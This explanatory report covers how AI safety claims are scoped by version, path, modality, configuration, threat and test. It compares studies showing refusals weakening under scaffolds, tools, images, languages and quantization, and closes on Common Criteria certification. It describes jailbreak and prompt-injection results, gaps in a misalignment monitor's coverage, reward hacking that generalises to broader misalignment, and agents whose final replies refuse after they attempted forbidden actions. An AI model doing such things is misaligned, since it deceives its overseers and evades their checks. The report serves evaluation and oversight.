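# Scoping AI safety claims to the deployments they cover

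## What is the scope of a safety claim?

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model or product has some safety property, such as refusing requests for help with weapons or ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Developers publish such claims when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators rely on them. The scope of a claim is the set of versions, routes of access, kinds of input, settings and threats for which the developer asserts it. Scope matters because the same model reaches people through an app, several programming interfaces and other companies' clouds, often with different protections on each. A restriction on one route can leave another open. In January 2026, X restricted image editing by the chatbot Grok, but the restrictions did not at first apply to the separate Grok app.

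### Models, systems and deployments

The model is the set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. The system is the model together with its safeguards, which are any measures that reduce harm, whether trained into the weights or added around the model. A deployment is the system as users reach it through one deployment path, such as a consumer app, an endpoint of an API (the interface through which other software calls the model), a cloud reseller, or a download of the weights. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. The comparison suits safety well because crash ratings are given to whole cars rather than engines.

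Two more terms describe what happens on a given path. Modality is the kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or actions taken with tools. Configuration is the settings in force when the model runs: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), how much the model reasons before answering, the active tools and filters, and the provider's terms for keeping data.

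Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that use the same model weights with different safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. A statement about what "the model" refuses could therefore be true of Fable and false of Mythos, and Anthropic notes throughout which one it tested.

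Developers publish most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. One is the model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, evaluations and limitations. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one to two pages. Scope was part of the original proposal, which asked for the model's version, its intended users, the conditions of testing and the uses outside its purpose. One sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

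A system card covers a model together with the safeguards and products around it. Procope, Cheema and colleagues proposed the format at Meta in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* because documents on single models may miss how several models, ordinary software and human reviewers work together. Meta released its first system card, on how Instagram ranks posts, in February 2022. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) illustrates the need for the format with image classifiers that all predict what is in a picture but may flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another.

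OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, credits model cards and system cards as inspiration. It lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers on users' prompts separately from improvements to the model itself. OpenAI went back to the older name, "model card", when it released weights for anyone to download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. The label is only a rough guide, though, because AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud, describes blocking classifiers, which are part of the system.

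A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Companies often sell guardrails as separate products, and a business that runs downloaded weights may need one to replace the protections a hosted service would have provided. A vendor's claim about a guardrail is about the filter, whichever model it is used with.

### Which protections change with the path

Large commercial models have several layers of safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them for a model released in September 2026. The innermost layer is refusal, which training builds into the weights. It therefore varies less than the other layers between ways of accessing the model, but it still varies. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and a customer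 who calls the same model with another prompt may not get that improvement. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could do this to gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that the company would be unable to revoke access.

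Classifiers sit around the weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as small automated systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs and block the response. On Astra, fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks and pass them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. Classifiers can vary by path, product and customer. They can also stay in place when a different company sells the model. According to AWS, Fable 5 keeps its biology and cybersecurity classifiers on Amazon's cloud, where a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response containing a refusal code.

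Monitoring covers longer stretches of activity and can interrupt them. Astra's misalignment monitor checks the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor's coverage and its power to intervene depend on how users access the model. OpenAI runs it in ChatGPT, in its coding product Codex and on the Responses API, but not on the Chat Completions API, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests on the Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier, and for those the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor stops a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas on the API the task ends.

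The outermost layer is enforcement against accounts, which can include extra monitoring, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. OpenAI says its thresholds and practices vary by product surface. An API account may belong to a business with thousands of users, so OpenAI lets the business attach an identifier to each user's traffic and can then act against individual users. When someone runs downloaded weights, there is no account to ban, and there is no classifier or monitor unless that person installs one.

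### The full form of a claim

A complete safety claim has eight parts: property P holds for version V, on path D, for modality M, in configuration C, against threat T, as measured by test E on date t. In an invented example, version 2.1 of a model, reached through the consumer app with default settings, refused 97% of a fixed set of 500 undisguised typed requests for help making chemical weapons on 1 September. Companies more often publish something like "the model refuses weapons requests", and each part they omit lets readers assume the claim covers more than was tested.

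| Missing term | What a reader may assume |
|---|---|
| Property (P) | It gives a flat refusal, every time, for every kind of weapon |
| Version (V) | Later updates under the same name behave the same way |
| Path (D) | The app, the API and the resellers all give the same protection |
| Modality (M) | A photographed or spoken request fares no better than a typed one |
| Configuration (C) | The refusal survives a customer's own system prompt, extra tools or relaxed filters |
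| Threat (T) | It holds against someone who disguises the request and keeps trying |
| Test (E) | The test questions resembled what dangerous users ask |
| Date (t) | The result is still true |

The choice of test can affect a safety result more than readers might expect. OpenAI gives Astra a score of 0.998 for safe responses to severe biological requests, measured on the model's own answers with no outside filter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on, using its own question set, and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. The two organisations asked different questions and scored the answers differently (SecureBio counts an evasive answer with no real substance as a refusal), so the gap does not mean that the safeguards made the model worse, and neither figure can replace the other. A claim that Astra "refuses biological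 weapons requests" could be based on either figure.

The choice of scorer is also part of the test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful prompts that two commercial models had refused, then used automated judges to find cases where a model now complied. The judges flagged 312 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 19. The reviewers rejected the rest because the rewording had changed the prompt's intent, the model had not really complied, or they could not decide.

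Configuration can greatly change a result. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of a security flaw). With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI intended both results, and readers learn almost nothing from a claim about exploit-writing that leaves out the access level.

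Threats differ in the number of attempts an attacker makes as well as in the kind of attack. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are attacks that plant instructions in material the model reads. That figure counts each query separately. The risk from a persistent attacker is better measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The security firm Gray Swan estimated this chance at 8.5% for 15 attempts at each scenario, using a different set of attacks.

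The scope of a safety claim includes the model version and the evaluation date, because results go out of date quickly. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in the month after release, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. It also cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers on language models, of which 18.4% gave an explicit evaluation date. The same paper recommends treating the model, prompt and scaffold (the software that feeds a model its tasks and tools) together as the "target of evaluation", a term that Common Criteria, the international security-certification scheme, also uses for the exact product under test.

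*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a similar list, asking that papers state which system the researchers evaluated, in what environment, with which components present and with what uncertainty. The first item distinguishes a training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) from the production configuration, a difference that is easy to miss when a paper says only "version". The eight-part form has no separate letter for uncertainty, which belongs with the test, as an error range on the result and an error rate for the judge.

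### Counting what a test covers

Suppose a developer offers a model in three modalities (text, images and audio), on five paths (a consumer app, two API endpoints and two cloud resellers) and in three configurations (the default, maximum reasoning effort, and a customer's own system prompt). That makes 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 combinations. If the developer tests only text, on two of the paths, in the default configuration, the tests cover 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 combinations and provide no direct evidence about the other 43.

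The example is fairly modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock as ways to reach the model, and the API alone has more than one endpoint. The developer guide to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and related models gives six levels of reasoning effort for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, and system prompts and tools add more configurations. Versions and threats would multiply the total again.

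Two out of 45 is still a poor measure of the test's value. The two tested combinations might receive most of the traffic, or the riskiest users might use one of the others. Some combinations do not exist. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, marks audio translation as unsupported. If audio in the example worked only in the consumer app, it would account for 3 combinations instead of 15, and the total would fall to 33.

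A developer can cover further combinations without testing each one by giving a transfer argument, which is a stated reason, backed by evidence, to expect a result to hold somewhere untested. For example, a developer has a reasonable case for applying a text result about refusals to a reseller if the reseller serves the same version with the same classifiers at the same thresholds, the refusals depend on nothing else, and a small sample of requests through the reseller gives matching results. The argument fails if the property depends on a layer that the other path lacks. No result about Astra's misalignment monitor can carry over to Chat Completions, for instance, because the monitor does not run there. Transfer from text to images is harder to argue because identical weights may respond differently to a request in a different form. OpenAI ran separate tests on Astra with requests that combine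 text and pictures instead of relying on a transfer argument. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a separate system card for its image product.

### Three different faults

A safety claim is false if the property it asserts fails within its stated scope. Outsiders can show this only for claims they can test. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that prompting the model could test 29 of them. A standard set of harmful prompts was relevant to 17. For nine of those, a change from refusal to compliance would count against the claim, and the researchers found confirmed counterexamples to six.

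A claim may also be true of what the developer tested but state no scope, and then people can argue indefinitely about whether a counterexample refutes it. The group examined one such sentence in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, which says that the model's habit of abstaining on certain questions "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Anthropic wrote it about results on a question-answering test of bias. The researchers applied it to the model's behaviour generally, asked for slurs against Asian Americans in a reworded prompt, and got a list five times out of five. This contradicts the sentence if it describes the model's general behaviour, but not if it describes only the test results. Naming the test in the sentence would have made clear which one Anthropic meant.

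Lastly, a developer may state the scope of a true claim where few people will read it. The summary at the start of Astra's card says that OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment. The exception for Chat Completions appears in a subsection of the card's tenth part. Someone who builds on that endpoint and reads only the summary could easily assume that the monitoring applies there. OpenAI also publishes the summary on a separate web page, *Safety overview*, which refers readers to the full card.

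Few people will read a whole system card to find the scope of a claim. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long, and the one for their predecessors was 319. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the longer card, a regular reader of such documents writes that at that length "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". The summary can state the scope briefly. For example, one sentence in Anthropic's own summary reports that safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and names both the deployment path, claude.ai, and the setting responsible, the system prompt.

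## Does a safety result from one configuration hold in another?

Developers test some combinations of path, modality and configuration and argue that the results transfer to the rest. Experiments from 2026 show that these arguments often fail. Changing only the setting can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, or sometimes more, though some changes make almost no difference. A developer can often check whether a result transfers by running a few hundred prompts in both settings, as long as the test measures the same thing in each.

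### Wrapping a model in several calls

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras put the same questions to six models directly through an API and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

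The questions came from four safety benchmarks. Three are multiple choice. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the third measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The fourth combines two sets of prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, to check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points for counting a scaffold as equivalent to direct use.

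Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences between direct calls and both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the measured rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

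These averages are a poor guide to any one model. On sycophancy, map-reduce moved the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and Llama 4's rose 18.8 points (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The multi-agent average also masks a large drop in accuracy, from 84.9% to 67.9%, on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer. Strong instructions to check for bias may explain this drop. In a further experiment, they made models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. Of the 12 pairings of a scaffold with a benchmark, only four met the 2-point margin.

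Much of the map-reduce loss comes from missing answer options. The first call receives the full multiple-choice question and writes sub-questions, usually without the options. The workers answer these in free text, and the last call receives the original question again and has to turn their answers into a choice. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the first call, but in no more than five inputs at any worker position. A worker on a BBQ question usually was not given "not answerable" as a choice, although it is often the correct one.

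Gringras then gave the options back to the workers, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus 4.6 now answered 186 safely, compared with 157 under map-reduce before the change and 189 when called directly. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss. Because the note also changed the workers' instructions, the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options alone.

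Question format changes scores even when no scaffold splits up the question. On matched questions, models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when they answered in their own words than when they picked an option. Free-text scores were also higher by 5.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, but they were 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model scored the free-text ones. The format also changed which model ranked first on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in free text.

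Part of the map-reduce effect is therefore a change in measurement, because the workers had the same weights but answered a different question from the one the benchmark scores. A business whose users never supply answer options would avoid this loss but could still see others. The refusal benchmark has no answer options, yet Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of its unsafe prompts under map-reduce, down from 94.4%. The average score on that benchmark still rose by 8.4 points, because three quarters of its prompts are harmless and some models wrongly refused far fewer of those.

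Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small partly because gains and losses cancel out. DeepSeek's scores on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffold. Gringras then estimated how well one combined safety score would preserve the models' relative standing on other benchmarks and scaffolds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on a single combined score.

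Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. The ReAct scaffold's limited tools matter more to anyone building agents. It had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, so its near-zero average does not cover agents that can send money or open medical records.

### From chat to tool use

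Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this misalignment when the models moved from chat to agentic tasks, and safety tests with chat-like prompts did not detect it. Other researchers have since directly measured the difference tools make by giving a model the same harmful request with and without them.

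Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, changed the setting one step at a time. They took requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and gave them to eight open-weight models. First the models answered in ordinary chat. Then the researchers added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, made the tools visible while still asking for an answer in words, and finally told the model to call the tool. Refusal rates for four of the models were:

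| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in words | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusal fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points, between chat and the last step, when the models were told to act. The agent-style prompt had no consistent effect on its own, and most of the decline began when the tools became visible. Chat scores hardly predicted the final ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat, but about an eighth as often when both were told to act.

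The scoring method changed partway through, which raises the same worry as Gringras's question formats. A language model judged the answers in the first two conditions, and a program looked for specific tool calls in the others. That switch could explain some of the drop when tools are added, but not the further drop in the last column, because the same program scored the last two conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones both with and without tools. The link between detecting harm and refusing did not transfer, since the models with tools needed much stronger signs of harm before they refused.

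A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still make an unsafe tool call in response to it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets with and without tools. They defined 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval, and used fixed rules to detect them. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

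Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models a lot. It cut Gemma 3 27B's figure from 25% to 3%, while Qwen3-14B's fell only from 63% to 39%. A claim about tool use therefore has to specify the system prompt.

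*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found this problem in all six commercial models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some runs, each model's final reply refused the request although the model had already attempted the forbidden action. This still happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs with harmful requests when the system prompt stressed safety. A reviewer who read only the replies would have counted all 219 as successful refusals. Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive.

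### From text to images

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, models that accept images were more likely to fail to refuse when they used tools. This seems to happen partly because the original request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Showing the models the request and image again before their final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

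Images can have a large effect on refusals even without tools. *MMAligner* (2026) compares text requests with versions of the same meaning that combine text and a picture, on four open models. With the picture versions, average refusal of unsafe requests fell by 31.61%, and two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5%. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the requests and failed to refuse them, rather than missing a harmful intent that a picture may express less clearly. They based this on a check of whether the answers that were not refusals addressed the harmful intent.

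Some of what a model learns about refusing text requests carries over to other kinds of input. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" in a model, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model refuses. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that directions found with text alone also work for images and video. Strengthening the pattern raised refusal of one set of harmful video requests by 59.4% in Qwen3-VL, but the method can also make a model refuse safe images. These results suggest that a model trained to refuse in text will have some tendency to refuse in other modalities, though that tendency may be too weak to matter unless someone strengthens it. A developer cannot use these results to predict a model's refusal rate for images from its rate for text. The study did not test speech.

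### From English to other languages

The most careful comparison of languages found fairly small gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but several did better on privacy.

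Deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards worked better outside English. On these prompts, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The exercise relied on single runs of two older models, so small differences between languages mean little.

Gaps can be much larger in languages with less training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models with 100 harmful prompts in each language. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused every English prompt, but they refused 7% and 60% of the Somali prompts, respectively. But a model that doesn't refuse does not always give harmful help. Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and some of the Somali answers may have been similarly useless.

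A model may be safer or less safe in another language than in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmful prompts in several Indian languages. In a setting made to look like ordinary deployment, Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada. A developer cannot estimate the refusal rate in another language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English rate, because some models refuse more often in the other language.

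Translation can also spoil the test. Vij and colleagues found that an automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. One translated prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would have been harmless there.

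### From one precision or host to another

People who run open-weight models on their own machines often use quantized copies, which round each weight to save memory. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies, which allow only 16 values for each weight, on the same prompts. Safety behaviour changed in two of the models, in opposite directions. When the test supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original, according to an automated judge. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

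Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious when its weights were rounded to 4 bits. On 400 prompts written to get around its safeguards, the original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in random patterns, and the average effect was close to zero, so the result depended on the exact rounding errors. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither model's behaviour, so a safety claim that specifies only "4-bit" is too vague.

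Developers usually check whether a smaller copy of a model still answers questions well, but a copy can pass that check and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models at three levels of precision. Differences between models were larger than any effect of precision, but two models stopped refusing many harmful medical requests at 4 bits. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had kept its medical accuracy better than any other model in the study.

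A model's average refusal rate can also stay steady while its responses to individual prompts change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a related setting, the precision of the model's working memory of the conversation. With that memory at 4 bits, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of a set of harmful prompts, against 37.5% at full precision, but it complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had refused at full precision. At 2 bits, the models in the study no longer refused between about half and nearly all of the prompts they had refused at full precision.

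Kaya argues that changed labels on individual prompts prove little on their own. Reducing models to 8-bit precision, which hardly affects their other abilities, changed the label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts but moved the overall refusal rate by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A claim about a refusal rate can therefore remain true after a change of precision that would make a claim about one particular request false.

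*Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists ways in which an honest host's version of a model can differ from the original: the host's software may split text into tokens differently, batch requests together or use different numerical routines. Some hosts also serve a lower-precision copy without saying so, so customers may not know which precision they are getting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured price, speed and other features across hosts, concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service.

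Hosts may also add their own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) describes an audit of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. The researchers compared the number of tokens in their own messages with the number the host reported. Five endpoints reported extra tokens, a sign of a hidden system prompt. The audit tested whether hosts served the advertised model and did not measure refusals. But system prompts have large effects in tool use, so a hidden one is a good reason to doubt that results carry over.

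Gringras ran into two hosting problems while collecting data. OpenRouter, one route to Gemini 3 Pro, limited the length of answers, and 3.0% of the multiple-choice answers collected through it were unreadable, compared with 0.6% on Google's own services. The study counted unreadable answers as unsafe, so the limit could make the same model look slightly less safe. Gringras also threw out 2,000 sycophancy results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

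### When a transfer argument is good enough

Several changes had little or no effect on refusal. The 8-bit copies in Kaya's study kept their refusal rates, and so did the models that Rodríguez and colleagues gave an agent-style prompt without tools. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine configurations that varied the language of different parts of the prompt. Testing every combination from scratch would waste effort that developers could put into testing riskier changes, such as giving a model access to tools.

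The evidence on whether safety results carry over to new model versions is mixed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from one family behave more alike than models from different families, even across generations. For example, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors. An older version's results can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are weak evidence for a claim about the new one.

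A sound argument that a safety result transfers needs a reason that applies to the property being tested. Equal capability is a poor reason to expect the same refusals from a copy, given what happened to Qwen2.5-7B, and identical weights and safeguards are a much better one. The developer should then decide how large a difference would matter before running the same prompts in both settings with the same scorer.

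Such a check can be fairly small. If a developer runs n prompts in both settings and the label changes on a share d of them, about equally in each direction, the 90% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate extends about 1.645 × √(d/n) either side of zero. To keep the interval within a margin m, the developer needs roughly n = d × (1.645/m)² prompts. If labels change on 10% of prompts, as they did for one of the 8-bit copies, a 5-point margin takes about 110 prompts and a 2-point margin about 680. These are minimums, because any shift in the measured rate uses up part of the margin. If the rate shifts by 2 points, only 3 points of a 5-point margin remain, and the developer needs about 300 prompts.

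The developer also needs to know that the check would notice a failure. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested their scoring tool on normal models and on copies with the refusal behaviour removed. The tool separated the two groups well when it used its more capable judges and auditors (the models that write the test questions). The smallest judge model rated 44% of serious failures as minor or acceptable, so a check that relied on it could have passed an unsafe system. Repeating the test also made the scores more stable. For the normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues treat a test with any change to its questions, scorer or settings as a new instrument, whose scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

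A quick check works best for changes that don't require a new test, such as a new host, a different precision or a reseller's API. When the model gains tools, the developer has to define forbidden actions and watch for them, because a count of written refusals no longer measures safety. Testing in a new language requires prompts that make sense in that language and reviewers who can read the answers. Image requests need their own test set.

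Confirming a very low failure rate takes many prompts in any setting. If a model passes 100 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that a failure rate of 0.2% holds in a new configuration, a developer needs about 1,500 prompts without a failure.

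## How does Common Criteria state what a certificate covers?

Common Criteria is a set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, printers and smart cards, also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Countries that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognise one another's certificates. Before a laboratory tests anything, a company that wants a certificate must write down which product or part of a product it is submitting, in which settings and against which threats. AI developers, by contrast, choose for themselves how much to publish about the settings behind a safety result.

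### From application to certificate

The vendor makes the product, and a sponsor, often the vendor itself, requests the evaluation. An independent laboratory examines the product. A certification body, usually a national one, oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Combitech, a Swedish company that runs an evaluation laboratory, names several of these parties in each entry of its list *Current certifications*. For one login product in 2026, OpenText is both sponsor and vendor, and Combitech is the laboratory. The European Union now has its own version of the scheme, which builds on a Common Criteria framework that 17 member states already used, according to ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme*.

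The vendor starts by writing a security target, which defines the exact thing under test (the target of evaluation, or TOE), its assumed surroundings, and the security claims the vendor makes for it. According to Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022), the vendor and the laboratory use this document before and during the evaluation to agree on what to evaluate, and the buyer uses it afterwards to see what the laboratory evaluated.

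The evaluation has to settle whether the product's security controls are sufficient and whether they are correct. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats, assuming they work as claimed. They are correct if they do work as claimed. The laboratory judges sufficiency from the security target, and correctness from the product, its design documents and its tests. A product whose controls all work as claimed can still fail on sufficiency if those controls don't counter the threats.

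The laboratory reports its findings to the certification body. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and a certification report and adds the product to a public list. Buyers can also read the security target, though the published version may leave some parts out, since Common Criteria's *Publications* page includes a document on sanitising security targets for publication. The certificate means that the product met the claims in its security target, and it does not support other claims the vendor makes, such as those in a brochure.

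### Inside a security target

A TOE reference gives the developer, product and version number, as in Common Criteria's invented example, "MauveCorp MauveRAM Database v5.12". The security target has its own title, version and date because different customers may each have the same version of a product evaluated. An exact product version may therefore not be enough to identify which claims a laboratory checked.

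The TOE overview comes next, in a few paragraphs written for buyers looking through a catalogue. MauveRAM's overview describes a networked database for up to 1,024 simultaneous users, with password, token and biometric logins and configurable audit records. The overview also has to identify the product's type and the main hardware and software that the product needs but the evaluation doesn't cover.

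A longer description then defines the boundary of the target of evaluation (TOE). The physical scope lists the hardware, firmware, software and guidance documents that make up the TOE, and the logical scope describes its security functions. Together, they should leave no doubt about whether a given part or feature is in the TOE. This matters most when the TOE is hard to separate from the product around it. Common Criteria gives the examples of a smart card chip evaluated without its cryptographic processor and a cryptographic processor evaluated without the rest of the chip.

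A third example is a database application without the remote client software that people normally use with it. If MauveRAM's vendor drew the boundary there, the evaluation would not cover a flaw in the client, even if most users reached the database through that client. The client would be part of the "operational environment", which is everything outside the boundary, including the rest of the product.

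The security target must also define the problem the product is meant to solve. The vendor must describe each threat in terms of an agent, an asset and an adverse action, such as an outsider (the agent) copying (the action) customer records (the asset). The vendor also lists any organisational policies the product must help enforce, and its assumptions about the product's surroundings. A database vendor might assume that the server is in a locked room and that its administrators are trustworthy.

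The buyer is responsible for making the assumptions true. If a vendor assumes that the server is in a locked room, it doesn't have to show that the database resists someone who can open the server's case, so the buyer has to keep the room locked. The evaluator's handbook, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), requires the laboratory to check that each assumption is clear enough for buyers to compare with their own site. Buyers who misunderstand an assumption may run the product in a place where it isn't secure.

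The vendor then divides the solution into objectives for the TOE and for its surroundings. Every threat must trace to at least one objective, and every assumption to an objective for the surroundings. The laboratory fails the security target if either link is missing. It also judges whether achieving the objectives would be enough to remove or reduce each threat.

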